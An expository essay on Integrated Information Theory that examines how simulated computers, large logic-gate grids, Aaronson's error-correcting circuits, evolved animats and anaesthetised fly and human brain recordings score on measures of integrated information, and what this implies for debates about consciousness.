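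The result depends on the design of the computer and on the version of IIT. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic computers, whose hardware imitates networks of neurons, could form large complexes. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were similar enough to a human brain's. Under the 2025 revision, both systems have a φs of 0 because they consist of deterministic logic gates, so the original contrast disappears. Marshall and colleagues plan to add randomness to a target circuit and to a neuromorphic computer that simulates it.

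### Function or physical structure

These comparisons show that integrated information depends on how physical units affect one another, not on the function of the whole system. This conflicts with functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, not the material or mechanism behind it. Computational functionalism holds that performing the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) states that if IIT is right, functionalism about consciousness is false.

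But "the same function" can mean several things. Albantakis and colleagues describe three circuits of three units that give the same outputs for the same inputs and go through equivalent sequences of states. Two of them are the counters whose Φ values differed almost sixfold. A functionalist who cares only about outputs and the overall pattern of transitions between internal states would have to treat all three alike, but one who also cares about how the parts interact would not.

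Doerig and colleagues defend the stricter kind of functionalism, on which a theory must describe consciousness by "what it does, and not how it does it". They count it against IIT that functionally equivalent systems can get different scores. But their view makes it hard to say why a gigantic table of responses shouldn't be conscious if it behaves like a person.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, avoid this problem by giving up the idea that inputs and outputs are enough. They compare systems by how internal and external interventions change both their internal activity and their outputs. A table of responses or an unfolded network can then differ from a brain even if it behaves identically. But they argue that a simulation whose own physical states have the same internal organization as a conscious brain would also be conscious,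 provided that consciousness depends on this organization. In their view, critics who deny that a simulation is conscious have to name the structure it lacks, because being called a simulation is not a reason to deny it.

IIT does specify one, so the remaining disagreement is about which interventions matter. If an experimenter switched the simulated state of P in the computer's register at the right moment, the simulated circuit would respond eight updates later, just as the real circuit responds to a change in P. If only interventions on the simulated units count, the computer has the same organization as the circuit. Under IIT, interventions on all 117 units count, and the four registers aren't the relevant parts merely because the program uses them to represent P, Q, R and S. Kanai and Ma leave it to each theory of consciousness to specify which interventions are admissible, so their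 framework doesn't resolve the disagreement.

A functionalist can also reinterpret feedback as a feature of the algorithm. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that some researchers interpret recurrent processing theory this way. The theory links consciousness to feedback in the brain. Under this interpretation, a program that repeatedly uses its earlier results would meet the theory's feedback requirement even on a computer whose φs is 0.

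Defenders of IIT already deny that consciousness is a kind of computing, so they think the theory should give these circuits different scores. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch draw an analogy to a computer that simulates a giant star, which does not bend space-time around itself. But a computer that simulates a calculator does add. The analogy supports IIT only if consciousness is more like gravity than like addition, and we can't tell which it is by comparing equivalent circuits.

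## Large grids and error-correcting circuits

If integrated information depends on how units affect one another and not on what the whole system achieves, a circuit that achieves almost nothing could still score very high. Balduzzi and Tononi described such a circuit in 2008, a square grid of XOR gates with n gates along each side. It scores n bits on their measure in every state, so a grid of a million gates scores 1,000 bits. The same paper describes a parity network, in which every unit computes the parity of all units, including itself, and which scores 1 bit whether it has four units or a million.

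### Where the cut falls

The grid's minimum partition runs straight through the middle. Suppose each gate takes the XOR of its neighbours above, below, left and right. The cut then replaces one input with noise for each of the n gates on either side of it. Noise on one input makes an XOR gate's output random, so these 2n gates no longer carry information about the past of their own half. The two halves together specify n² − 2n bits. The intact grid specifies n² − n bits, because under this rule 2ⁿ different previous states lead to the same present state. The cut therefore loses n bits.

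Cutting off a single corner gate would lose only 1 bit, but the correction for size rules out that cut. The loss is 1 bit per gate isolated, whereas cutting the million-gate grid down the middle loses 1,000 bits for the 500,000 gates in each half, or 0.002 bits per gate.

The score therefore grows with the length of the boundary between the halves, while the number of gates grows with the area. The grid of a million gates has 999,000 bits of effective information, of which only 1,000 are integrated. Balduzzi and Tononi call grids inefficient for this reason. Eight AND gates wired irregularly to maximize the score reach 3.75 bits in one state, but a grid of nine AND gates never exceeds 2.3 bits. Links between distant parts of a grid can raise its score, because they also cross the boundary.

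In the parity network, all units compute the same thing, so they always agree. Together they specify only whether the number of active units was odd or even, which is 1 bit. Any cut feeds noise into every unit and removes that bit, so the network's integrated information is 1 bit. Balduzzi and Tononi show that integrated information is on average at most 1 bit for any network of binary units that all receive the same inputs and perform the same computation.

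Neither result fits the idea that the measure tracks joint computation. In a parity network of a million units, each unit combines a million inputs, while a gate in the grid combines at most four. The grid scores a thousand times higher because its gates combine different inputs. The power of the computation doesn't explain the scores either. Balduzzi and Tononi also analyse the Game of Life, a grid in which a cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours were on, and stays on if two or three were. An infinite Game of Life grid can contain a computer that runs any program, and Balduzzi and Tononi find it unsurprising that such a powerful system can have an unlimited score. But its score is roughly proportional to n, like that of the XOR grid, which they say has no higher-order structure at all. An XOR grid with every gate off scores n bits even though it stays off forever.

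### The same networks in later versions

These figures don't apply to IIT 4.0, which multiplies the loss on the cause side by the probability of the selected previous state. The grid above has 2ⁿ equally likely previous states, so its φs can't exceed n²/2ⁿ ibits, which is less than 0.1 for a ten-by-ten grid. The parity network's φs also shrinks as the network grows, to at most 0.02 ibits for ten units. A small change to the rule, in which each gate also counts its own state, makes the ten-by-ten grid reversible and so removes its penalty.

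The 2025 revision gives all noise-free circuits a score of 0 and also severely limits the scores of noisy grids. Specification can't exceed the number of binary units times the probability of the specified effect, and differentiation falls as that probability rises. For a million units, the smaller of the two therefore never exceeds 16 ibits, however the units are connected.

This limit applies to φs, but Φ grows much faster, as the six-unit lattice showed. Whether simple grids have too much integrated information is therefore now mainly a question about Φ.

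### Aaronson's code circuit

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used large scores like these to argue against IIT in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014). He takes IIT to address what he calls the "Pretty-Hard Problem" of which physical systems are conscious, leaving aside why there is any experience at all. He argues that because nobody can observe another system's experience, a theory has to be tested on clear cases. It should find that people are conscious, that rocks and livers are not, and that a room full of people has no consciousness beyond that of the people in it.

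His counterexample is based on the Reed–Solomon code, which protects the data on CDs and DVDs from scratches. The code treats a message as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's values at several points. For example, the message 3, 5 becomes the line 3 + 5x. Its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 13 and 18, and the code stores their remainders after division by 7, which are 1, 6 and 4. Any two of these determine the line, so a player can recover the message if one is lost.

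Aaronson's circuit has n units, each holding a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. At each step it treats the n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points. Every group of outputs then depends on every group of inputs as strongly as possible.

For each division of a system into two parts, Aaronson randomizes the inputs in one part, holds those in the other fixed, and takes the entropy of the second part's outputs. He repeats this in the other direction, adds the two results to get the loss, and divides by the number of units in the smaller part to correct for size. For the code circuit, each direction gives log₂ p bits for every unit in the smaller part, so every division has the same corrected loss, 2 log₂ p. The uncorrected loss ranges from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p across these tied divisions. Aaronson found no rule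 for choosing among them, so he considers the score undefined.

Aaronson resolves the tie by weakening the circuit so that it computes only half of the outputs and produces each one twice. One division, which keeps both copies of each output together, then becomes the minimum partition. The score is (n/2) log₂ p bits, half of all the information the circuit can hold. He estimates that with 10¹⁴ units, the score would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. He finds it disturbing that he had to halve the integration to get a well-defined large score.

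The choice of rule matters even more than he supposed. Balduzzi and Tononi did have a rule for ties in 2008. It selects the smallest uncorrected loss, which would give the original circuit only 2 log₂ p bits, regardless of n. IIT 4.0 selects the largest loss, so if the original circuit's outputs became its next inputs, it would get the highest possible φs for its size. The weakened circuit merges so many different pasts that its φs would be almost 0. The 2008 version and IIT 4.0 therefore rank the two circuits in opposite orders.

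A measure based on synergy would face the same objection. In the weakened circuit, no single input number gives any information about the outputs, but the inputs together determine them. All (n/2) log₂ p bits are therefore synergy among the inputs. The circuit combines its inputs thoroughly but performs no function that people would associate with a mind.

### Expanders and wiring

Aaronson argues that sparse circuits can achieve nearly the same integration as circuits with billion-input gates. This addresses the possible objection that no real gate has so many inputs, and that building one from smaller gates could lower the score, as it did for Balduzzi and Tononi's eight-input unit. In a low-density parity-check code, each check is the parity of only a few bits of the message, but the checks overlap so widely that large groups of outputs depend on large groups of inputs.

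The property behind this is *expansion*. Aaronson considers graphs with n points on each side where, for some fixed ε above zero, any k points on the left connect to at least (1 + ε)k points on the right, up to the maximum of n. If ε is 0.1, for example, any 10,000 gates send signals to at least 11,000 others. A square block of 10,000 gates in a grid has only 400 neighbours outside it. Three wires per gate are enough to make an expander, and random wiring usually produces one. Any cut that divides an expander into two large parts severs a number of wires proportional to the number of gates.

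The table compares how such scores grow with the number of gates, N, when the cut falls between large parts.

| Wiring | Inputs per gate | Growth of the score | Approximate score for a million gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 2 | constant | a few bits |
| Square grid | up to 4 | √N | 1,000 bits |
| Cube | up to 6 | N^(2/3) | 10,000 bits |
| Expander | as few as 3 | N | a fixed fraction of a million bits |
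| All-to-all parity | all N | constant | 1 bit |

Aaronson did not calculate the score of a particular sparse circuit, but he was confident that someone could build one with a provably large score. A reader of his post pointed out that an expander could also carry out useful computations, depending on its gates, so the graph alone proves little. Aaronson answered that using only XOR gates would be enough. The same reader doubted that so many long wires would fit into physical space. Aaronson replied that any limit on wiring would apply to brains too, since the white matter in the middle serves mainly as wiring.

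He also recalls Leslie Valiant's conjecture, from the 1970s, that highly integrated functions require comparatively large circuits. Valiant then refuted the conjecture by finding *superconcentrators* whose size grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Superconcentrators are networks that can link any group of inputs to any equally large group of outputs along separate paths. This is good evidence that large-scale integration doesn't require complicated computation.

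Aaronson concludes that a large amount of integrated information might be necessary for consciousness but can't be sufficient. He adds that running his circuits repeatedly on their own outputs avoids the objection that they are feedforward.

### Tononi's reply

Tononi answered with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes and disputes in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepts that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious, and adds that a plain square grid would be too.

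He first argues that science has often overturned common sense, such as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, so a theory of consciousness should be judged by facts and not by intuitions about circuits. Aaronson replies that clear cases give a word its meaning. If a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, people would replace the thermometer. In the comments, Adam McKenty objects that people learned about heat from many kinds of object, but each person observes consciousness in only one. Someone who had felt heat only in electric kettles might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug.

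McKenty's objection weakens the appeal to clear cases, especially for systems that have little in common with brains. Aaronson answers that heat should be compared to the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. This assumes that those signs are reliable for grids, which Tononi denies. But if intuitions about grids don't count as evidence, neither do the intuitions about photodiodes and cameras that Tononi used to motivate the theory.

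Tononi's second argument is that IIT explains facts about the brain. For example, surgeons can remove the cerebellum with little effect on consciousness, which IIT explains by its having few lateral connections despite its many neurons. Aaronson asks how Tononi can know that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own if he won't accept that a grid of XOR gates has none. If the cerebellum counts as a success for IIT, the grid has to count as a failure.

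Another commenter, Matt, gives the better answer to this. The evidence shows that the cerebellum contributes little to the consciousness a patient can report, and IIT can be tested on where that consciousness ends. The cerebellum therefore still counts as evidence, but only about the boundaries of reportable consciousness within a brain. IIT may draw those boundaries correctly and still be wrong about a grid that is not part of any brain.

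The third argument is about the experience of looking at a blank screen. The screen seems empty, but the viewer is aware of a great many locations, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. Tononi holds that some physical mechanism must specify all these relations through its causal power, and that a grid does so whether its elements are on or off. In his view the grid creates space from within, rather than representing it for an observer.

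Aaronson objects that seeing a wall is different from being one. This misreads the argument, which is about the mechanism behind the experience, not the wall. A third commenter, Will, notes that many brain areas associated with conscious vision are laid out roughly like grids. Aaronson's other objection is harder to answer. A rope also has a rich spatial structure, with points to the left of, to the right of and between others, yet IIT gave a row of gates a tiny score and a grid a large one.

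The contrast between one-dimensional and two-dimensional systems is less sharp in IIT 4.0. Mayeux's parity ring is only a closed row of units, yet its Φ is enormous. A defender of IIT can accept that some one-dimensional systems have rich experiences, but this adds another very simple system to those that count as conscious under IIT.

Aaronson later clarified, in a post on Griffith's view of the exchange, that he objects to a grid having vastly more consciousness than a person, not to its having some. After a workshop on IIT, Horgan collected responses in *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, and one respondent asked what a larger amount of consciousness in a grid could even mean. In IIT 4.0, it formally means that the grid's structure has a larger total of distinctions and relations. It would not follow that the grid feels pain, has thoughts or smells roses. But this definition also makes "more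 conscious" mean something quite different from what doctors mean when they compare an awake patient with a drowsy one.

### Why a grid might feel extended

In *Why does space feel the way it does?* (2019), Andrew Haun and Tononi develop the argument about the blank screen into a theory of spatial experience. They chose space because they think its structure is easier to discover by introspection than the structure of colour or pain. They name three main relations among the spots that make up the visual field. Spots can overlap (connection), overlapping spots can make up a larger one (fusion), and a spot can lie within another (inclusion). Other features follow from these relations. For instance, a spot's location depends on which spots contain it and which it overlaps, and its size depends on what it contains.

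Haun and Tononi then calculate the cause–effect structure of a small simulated network with grid-like connections. Neighbouring units specify joint causes and effects, which cover neighbouring patches of the grid. These patches overlap, combine and contain one another in the same ways as the spots. Haun and Tononi conclude that brain areas with grid-like connections support the experience of space.

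On this theory, the grid's repetitiveness is an advantage, as it was for the parity ring. Tononi and Boly also hold that even an experience of pure darkness and silence must be immensely rich. A high Φ for a uniform grid therefore need not indicate varied or useful computation.

The theory also makes the testable prediction that changing the connections within a grid-like area should distort experienced space, even if the neurons' activity stays the same. Theories that explain experience only by patterns of activity don't predict this. Such a result would support the link between lateral connections and spatial experience in people. It would not show that a grid has this experience by itself, because a participant's visual areas are connected to the rest of a conscious brain.

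The match between grid and space is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Many mathematical structures contain regions that overlap, combine and nest, including ordinary descriptions of space, which nobody thinks are conscious. Haun and Tononi explain why spatial experience would have its structure if experiences are cause–effect structures. Someone who rejects that identity can accept the match and say that the grid merely encodes the layout of space.

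### Power grids and efficient networks

In *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021), Merker, Williford and Rudrauf argue against the identity on different grounds. They claim that Φ measures global information transfer in differentiated networks. IIT therefore implies, they say, that power grids, gene-regulation networks, and some circuit boards and social networks are conscious. In their view, the cortex combines differentiation with integration because this serves a particular function, and IIT wrongly equates that function with consciousness.

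Network science has a measure to compare with this claim. *Efficient behavior of small-world networks* (2001) defines a network's *efficiency* as how well it exchanges information, and applies it to neural, communication and transport networks. It is calculated by dividing 1 by the number of links on the shortest path between two units, then averaging over all pairs. An all-to-all network has the maximum efficiency of 1. A square grid of a million units has an efficiency of only about 0.002, since a signal needs 1,998 steps to travel between opposite corners.

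Integrated information doesn't follow efficiency in these two cases. The all-to-all parity network scores 1 bit on the 2008 measure and the grid scores 1,000. Merker and colleagues could reply that the parity network isn't differentiated, because all its units do the same thing. The grid is a better counterexample to their claim. The measure covers only one time step, in which a gate's state reaches only its immediate neighbours. The grid scores high because no cut through it loses only a little information for its size, and this doesn't require any part to send information to distant parts.

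But Merker and colleagues are partly right, because long-range links make a grid more efficient and can also raise its integrated information. It is less certain that their examples have high integrated information. A power grid may have weak links between regions, and under IIT, the regions or still smaller parts would then be separate complexes. The whole grid's score depends on its wiring and on which physical parts count as units, and no one has calculated it.

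In their 2022 reply, Tononi and colleagues insist that only some physical substrates can support consciousness, so IIT does not attribute it to every connected system. This answers the charge that IIT implies consciousness is everywhere, but not the objection that it counts simple systems as conscious, since a large grid is one of the substrates that qualify. In *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2022) responded to the commentaries on their article, four of which were by proponents of IIT.

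### The grid in the dispute over pseudoscience

Grids also figured in a public dispute over whether IIT is scientific. In September 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience. One of their examples was an inactive grid of logic gates that performs no useful computation but might, according to IIT, be more conscious than a person. The critics also pointed to plants, which might be slightly conscious under the theory, and argued that a widely publicized brain experiment had not tested IIT's fundamental claims (Zimmer, 2025). According to *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (Daily Nous, 2023), the signatories worried about the theory's influence on clinical and ethical questions. Some researchers who had criticized IIT thought the letter was poorly argued.

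The example combines two complaints. One is that a conscious grid is absurd, which may be a reason to think IIT false but doesn't make it unscientific. The other is that nobody can test the claim. An inactive grid doesn't report or do anything, so the only evidence would have to come from tests of IIT in people, and those results would have to hold for systems without brains or behaviour. This complaint is justified for the grid but not for everything in the theory. Researchers could, for example, find Haun and Tononi's prediction about distorted space to be wrong. Aaronson had drawn a very different conclusion from grids in 2014, when he ranked IIT among the top 2% of mathematical theories of consciousness because it was precise enough to be refuted.

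Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set out the critics' case in more detail in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, a comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the accusation reveals a crisis in computational functionalism, the dominant view, which their "consciousness-first" approach challenges. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge separately in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* and looked for lessons the field could draw from the clash.

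The reply about functionalism has some force for the inactive grid. The grid's lack of useful computation counts against its being conscious only if consciousness requires such computation, and IIT denies this. But Aaronson's objection doesn't depend on functionalism. He assumes only that people are more conscious than DVD players, whatever consciousness is.

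## Agents evolved in harder and easier environments

Large grids can have a great deal of integrated information without doing anything useful, but circuits might acquire more of it when their task is difficult. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, tested this with small simulated agents that evolve to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. They predicted that agents would evolve more concepts and more integrated information in environments that require more memory. On average they did, although more than a third of the agents that ended with a perfect score had no integrated information.

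### The agents and their tasks

A network of at most eight binary units controls each agent: two sensors, up to four hidden units and two motors. Fixed logic tables determine each unit's next state, with no randomness. The hidden units can connect to one another and to themselves. The sensors get no input from the other units, and the motors send nothing back into the network, so a complex can contain only hidden units.

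The agent occupies three squares at the bottom of a grid 16 squares wide and 36 high, whose left and right edges join. At each step, a block falls one square and moves one square sideways, always in the same direction. Each of the agent's two outer squares has a sensor that turns on when the block is directly above it. Only a block at least three squares wide can turn on both sensors at once. One active motor moves the agent one square left or right. The agent catches the block if the two overlap when the block lands.

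In every task, the agent needs at least two successive readings to work out which way a block is moving. The tasks differ in how much memory the agent needs to tell the blocks' sizes apart.

| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Memory needed to tell sizes apart | Average final score | Runs ending with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | none, if both sensors are on | 94% | 13 of 50 |
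| 2 | 1 | 2 | one step | 94% | 22 of 50 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | one step | 83% | 0 of 50 |
| 4 | 3, 6 | 4, 5 | at least three steps | 80% | 0 of 50 |

Each run starts with 100 agents that have no connections. An agent's score is the share of 128 test blocks that it handles correctly. The program then draws the next generation at random, and each correct block multiplies an agent's chance of selection by 1.02. An agent with a perfect score is about three and a half times as likely to reproduce as one that gets half the blocks right. Selection does not use integrated information. Mutations change the genome, which encodes the wiring and the logic tables.

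Albantakis and colleagues carried out 50 runs of 60,000 generations for each task. At the end of each run, they traced one agent's ancestors back to the start and analysed their networks every 512 generations. They used two sets of measures from IIT 3.0, averaged over the states each network went through during the tests.

The first set covers all concepts in the whole network, up to 15, one for each combination of the four hidden units. These concepts don't require feedback, because a hidden unit between a sensor and a motor has both a cause and an effect in the network. The 2009 detectors had no such effects. The second set covers only the main complex, the one with the highest Φ, and includes its number of units, its concepts and its Φ.

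### More concepts in harder tasks

The next table compares the other conditions with Task 1. Each percentage is the chance that a randomly chosen run from that condition ends with a higher value than a randomly chosen run from Task 1, counting ties as half, so 50% would mean no difference. The percentages follow from the rank tests that Albantakis and colleagues report.

| Condition | More concepts in the network | Higher Φ (IIT 3.0) |
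|---|---|---|
| Task 2 | 72% | 63% |
| Task 3 | 66% | 64% |
| Task 4 | 67% | 66% |
| Task 3, nine fittest runs | 83% | 75% |
| Task 4, seven fittest runs | 92% | 91% |
| Task 1 with only one sensor | 80% | 71% |

All three harder tasks led to more concepts and higher Φ than Task 1, but the results overlapped a lot between runs. Task 4 stands out only in the runs that came close to mastering it. Albantakis and colleagues chose the fittest runs so that their average score matched that of Task 1, which removes differences in performance. But this compares the best seventh of the Task 4 runs with all the Task 1 runs, so the 92% probably overstates the effect of the task itself.

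Within runs, the number of concepts also correlated with fitness. The average rank correlation was 0.38 in Task 1, 0.55 in Task 2, 0.47 in Task 3 and 0.71 in Task 4. The correlations between Φ and fitness were lower, rising from 0.11 in Task 1 to 0.50 in Task 4. Some correlation is unavoidable because every run starts with no connections and therefore no concepts. But simple accumulation over time can't explain it, because when selection is random, only a few short-lived connections appear and existing networks fall apart within 1,000 generations.

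The one-sensor condition is the best evidence that task demands matter, because the blocks are the same as in Task 1. With one sensor disabled, no single reading reveals a block's size, so the agent has to remember earlier readings. The average score fell to 83%, but the number of concepts and Φ both rose. Disabling a motor also raised Φ. Adding 1% noise to the sensors made no difference on average, but agents had more concepts in the runs with the best scores under noise.

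### What the extra concepts might be

These increases don't simply reflect more information passing through the network. Albantakis and colleagues also measured the mutual information between the network's successive states, and it reached similar values with one sensor and with two. In two runs that both ended with a perfect score, it also didn't distinguish the agent with feedback from the one without.

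However, there is a less interesting explanation for the higher count. Agents with one sensor made up for the missing sensor by evolving more hidden units, and only hidden units can have concepts. A network that replaces a sensor with a hidden unit can therefore gain a concept while carrying the same amount of information.

The extra units also don't have to combine information. Suppose a row of hidden units stores a sensor's last few readings, with each unit copying the one before it and the last one driving a motor. Each unit has a cause and an effect, so each counts as a concept. An increase in concepts can therefore come from more storage or from more joint computation.

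Concepts that several units specify together would be better evidence of joint computation, and the fittest agent in Task 4 had some. Its complex consisted of three hidden units, A, B and C. In one typical state it had five concepts, one for each unit and one for each of the pairs AC and BC. When A and C are both on, they specify that A and C will be on and B off at the next step. The right motor is on in this state, so Albantakis and colleagues interpret the AC concept as "keep going right". This joint constraint has a recognizable role in behaviour, but the comparison between tasks counts single and joint concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from joint ones.

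The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the claim about conceptual richness, that small networks tend to evolve more irreducible constraints when they have to use more of their past input. Having many such constraints doesn't imply that a network has to use more of its past input, since a ring of identical parity units has a great many without performing any task.

### Perfect scores without integration

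Of the 13 agents with a perfect score in Task 1, seven had a Φ of 0, as did six of the 22 in Task 2. All seven in Task 1 evolved the same wiring, in which two hidden units each feed back to themselves but not to each other. These agents have memory, but a single unit can't be a complex under IIT 3.0, so their Φ is 0. In one of these runs, the score jumped when the network lost its complex. In another run, which ended with a complex, the score stayed at 87.5% for over 40,000 generations and reached 100% soon after the complex formed.

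Feedback between units mattered more in the harder tasks. The best agent without a complex scored 96.1% in Task 3 but only 89.8% in Task 4, where all eight runs that ended above 90% had a complex. Albantakis and colleagues concede that four hidden units without such feedback might still solve Task 4. A large enough feedforward network could, but *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) describes integrated networks as needing fewer units and connections. The limit of four hidden units therefore partly explains the result, and the experiment can't separate the need to combine information from the need to use few units.

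Evolution may also favour feedback because it offers more ways to succeed. Among the perfect Task 1 agents that appeared during the runs, those with a complex had 341 different transition tables and those without had 60. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that this variety helps a population survive mutations and adapt to change. That advantage would come from having many workable designs, whether or not any of them combines more information.

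The results also depend on the version of IIT. In IIT 4.0 a single unit can be a complex, so some agents that scored 0 might get a small positive score. Under the 2025 revision, all these agents would have a φs of 0 because their networks are deterministic.

### Later experiments

In *Phi fluctuates with surprisal* (2023), Olesen, Waade and colleagues repeated Task 1 with 50 runs and Task 4 with 100, again using IIT 3.0. Average Φ was higher in Task 4, but the difference was considerably smaller than in the 2014 study. They attribute this to more efficient evolution software, which produced 34 perfect agents in Task 1 and eight in Task 4.

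Φ averaged 0 over the whole trial in 22% of Task 1 trials and in 8.3% of trials of the harder Task 4. The median Φ was also lower in Task 1, at 0.09 compared with 0.18, but the upper quartile was higher, at 0.69 compared with 0.56. Olesen and colleagues conclude that the harder task favours having some integration more than having a lot. This weakens the idea that Φ measures how much a task demands.

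They also compared Φ with how unusual an agent's sensor readings were relative to those of perfect agents. In Task 4, the two rose and fell together in 5,611 trials and moved in opposite directions in 4,489. Both tended to change when the block first came into view, but new input could lower Φ as well as raise it.

More sensors can remove the need for integration. Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020), in *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, evolved groups of agents to move between two rooms without colliding. Agents that could sense walls and other agents on three sides performed better than those that could sense them only in front, and coped better with most changes to the environment, yet most had a Φ of 0. This agrees with the 2014 finding that Φ depends on what a network has to work out for itself. However, removing sensors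 from the standard design didn't raise Φ, because the agents then failed to learn the task. A few of the poor performers still had high Φ.

Agents that learn during their lifetime gave a partly contrary result. In *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information*, Sheneman, Schossau and Hintze (2019) evolved agents that had to discover which of four actions produced which movement. They used a variant of the whole-minus-sum score because IIT 3.0 would have taken too long to calculate. In the 13 of 200 runs that produced good learners, integration fell on average over evolution and fell further as each agent learned. (According to the abstract, learning increased integration, but the results show a decrease.) Good performance still required a minimum amount of integration. Sheneman and colleagues suggest that practice streamlines the computation, in which case a more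 skilled agent may need less integration than a beginner.

Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, studied agents that learn to steer round a racetrack. They compared the agents' prediction error with several measures, including IIT 4.0's Φ and φs, calculated for an internal model of two, three or four binary units. For individual observations, the correlation with error was between 0 and −0.2 for Φ and about 0 for φs. In the four-unit models, a simpler measure of the information passing between units had a strong negative correlation with average error, so better predictions went with more information flow. The agents all had the same task, so the study doesn't test whether harder tasks raise Φ under IIT 4.0, but it gives a reason not to assume that the IIT 3.0 results carry over.

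### Integrated information and the evolution of consciousness

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch use evolved agents to explain why consciousness evolved. They say IIT leaves open what experience is for. But they argue that natural selection will produce conscious organisms if consciousness is integrated information and integrated networks fit more functions into a limited number of units. They cite the block-catching agents and earlier agents that had to get through mazes, and say that better-adapted agents have more integrated information.

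The block-catching results support this only on average, and hardly at all in Task 1, where measures of the main complex rose significantly with fitness in just 12 of 50 runs. In the maze experiment, reported in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011), more conventional measures of information processing also correlated with fitness, though the paper suggests that integration may be the better measure when a task requires memory.

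The argument also assumes that consciousness is integrated information, and the agents can't provide evidence for that. Selection depends only on how many blocks an agent handles correctly, so the same networks would evolve with the same Φ whether or not IIT is true. Even according to IIT, these agents had no experience of their own, because they were only simulated on a conventional computer.

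## Measurements in brains that gain or lose consciousness

Brains are better than simulated agents for finding out which of these quantities correlates with experience. People and animals lose consciousness under anaesthesia and regain it afterwards, and a person can see a picture at one moment and miss the same picture at the next. Researchers can calculate several quantities from the same recordings and check which change with consciousness.

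Studies of brains that gain or lose consciousness have to approximate integrated information. The number of subsets and cuts grows too quickly with the number of elements for a whole brain to be analysed, and no experimenter can put a brain into each of its possible states. The studies therefore analyse a few signals at a time and use the recorded activity to estimate how one state leads to another.

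### Four channels at a time in the fly brain

Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal*, used a calculation close to the one the theory prescribes. They analysed recordings from 13 fruit flies, first awake and then under the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. A thin probe, inserted through the eye, recorded electrical activity from the edge of each fly's brain to its centre. This gave 15 signals, or channels, each reflecting the activity of many neurons. They used 18 seconds of rest from each condition.

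Leung and colleagues treated each channel as a binary unit that is on when its voltage is above the median. For each of the 1,365 groups of four channels, they counted how often each channel was on four milliseconds after each of the group's 16 joint states. They then applied IIT 3.0 to these frequencies as if they were the rules of a small circuit. This gave each group a Φ and 15 smaller values, one for every subset of its channels. They call these 15 values the integrated information structure, but unlike the structure in the theory, it omits which causes and effects each subset specifies.

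Φ fell significantly in 12 of the 13 flies. From the reported t-test, the average drop was about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the drops across flies, which is a moderate effect. The 15 smaller values fell as well. Leung and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell short stretches of wakefulness from short stretches of anaesthesia. Within a single fly, the structure was 8.6 percentage points more accurate than Φ, and it still did better after a penalty to offset the advantage of using 15 numbers instead of one. When the classifier was tested on a fly it had not been trained on, the structure's advantage shrank to 0.7 points, which could be chance.

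Under isoflurane, values fell proportionally most in single channels, and one channel's value distinguished wakefulness from anaesthesia about as well as Φ did. Leung and colleagues had expected the largest relative drops in subsets of three or four channels, because isoflurane disrupts communication between distant parts of the brain. A single channel has no parts to integrate. Leung and colleagues suggest that its value may reflect strong connections to itself, in which case it measures how well the channel predicts its own next state. They checked that the full structure's success was not due to single channels, but they did not compare the structure with a measure that ignores integration.

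*General anesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures* (Munoz, Leung and colleagues, 2020) applied a measure of that kind, statistical complexity, to recordings from flies under isoflurane. Statistical complexity is the amount of information about a signal's past that an observer must keep to predict its future as well as possible. It fell under anaesthesia even in single channels, so a measure can distinguish an awake fly from an anaesthetized one without detecting any interaction between parts of the brain.

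### Seen and unseen faces

Anaesthesia changes so much in a brain that many unrelated measures will change with it. *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography* (Haun, Oizumi and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by comparing what six neurosurgical patients saw while they were awake. The patients had electrodes on the surface of the temporal lobe. In the main task, they viewed a face with one eye and flashing coloured patterns with the other, and the patterns often made the face invisible. The same face at the same contrast could be clearly visible on one trial and invisible on the next. A second task showed faces followed by a noise image, and a third showed faces and other pictures without any mask.

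The measure was Φ* ("phi star"), an approximation of integrated information for recorded signals. The analyst first calculates the mutual information between the present state of a group of channels and their state a few milliseconds earlier, then subtracts an estimate of how much of it could still be decoded if the parts were treated as independent. Φ* is the difference at the minimum partition. Four channels have 11 subsets of two or more, so each group of four gave a pattern of 11 values. Haun and colleagues also calculated ordinary mutual information and entropy for the same 11 subsets.

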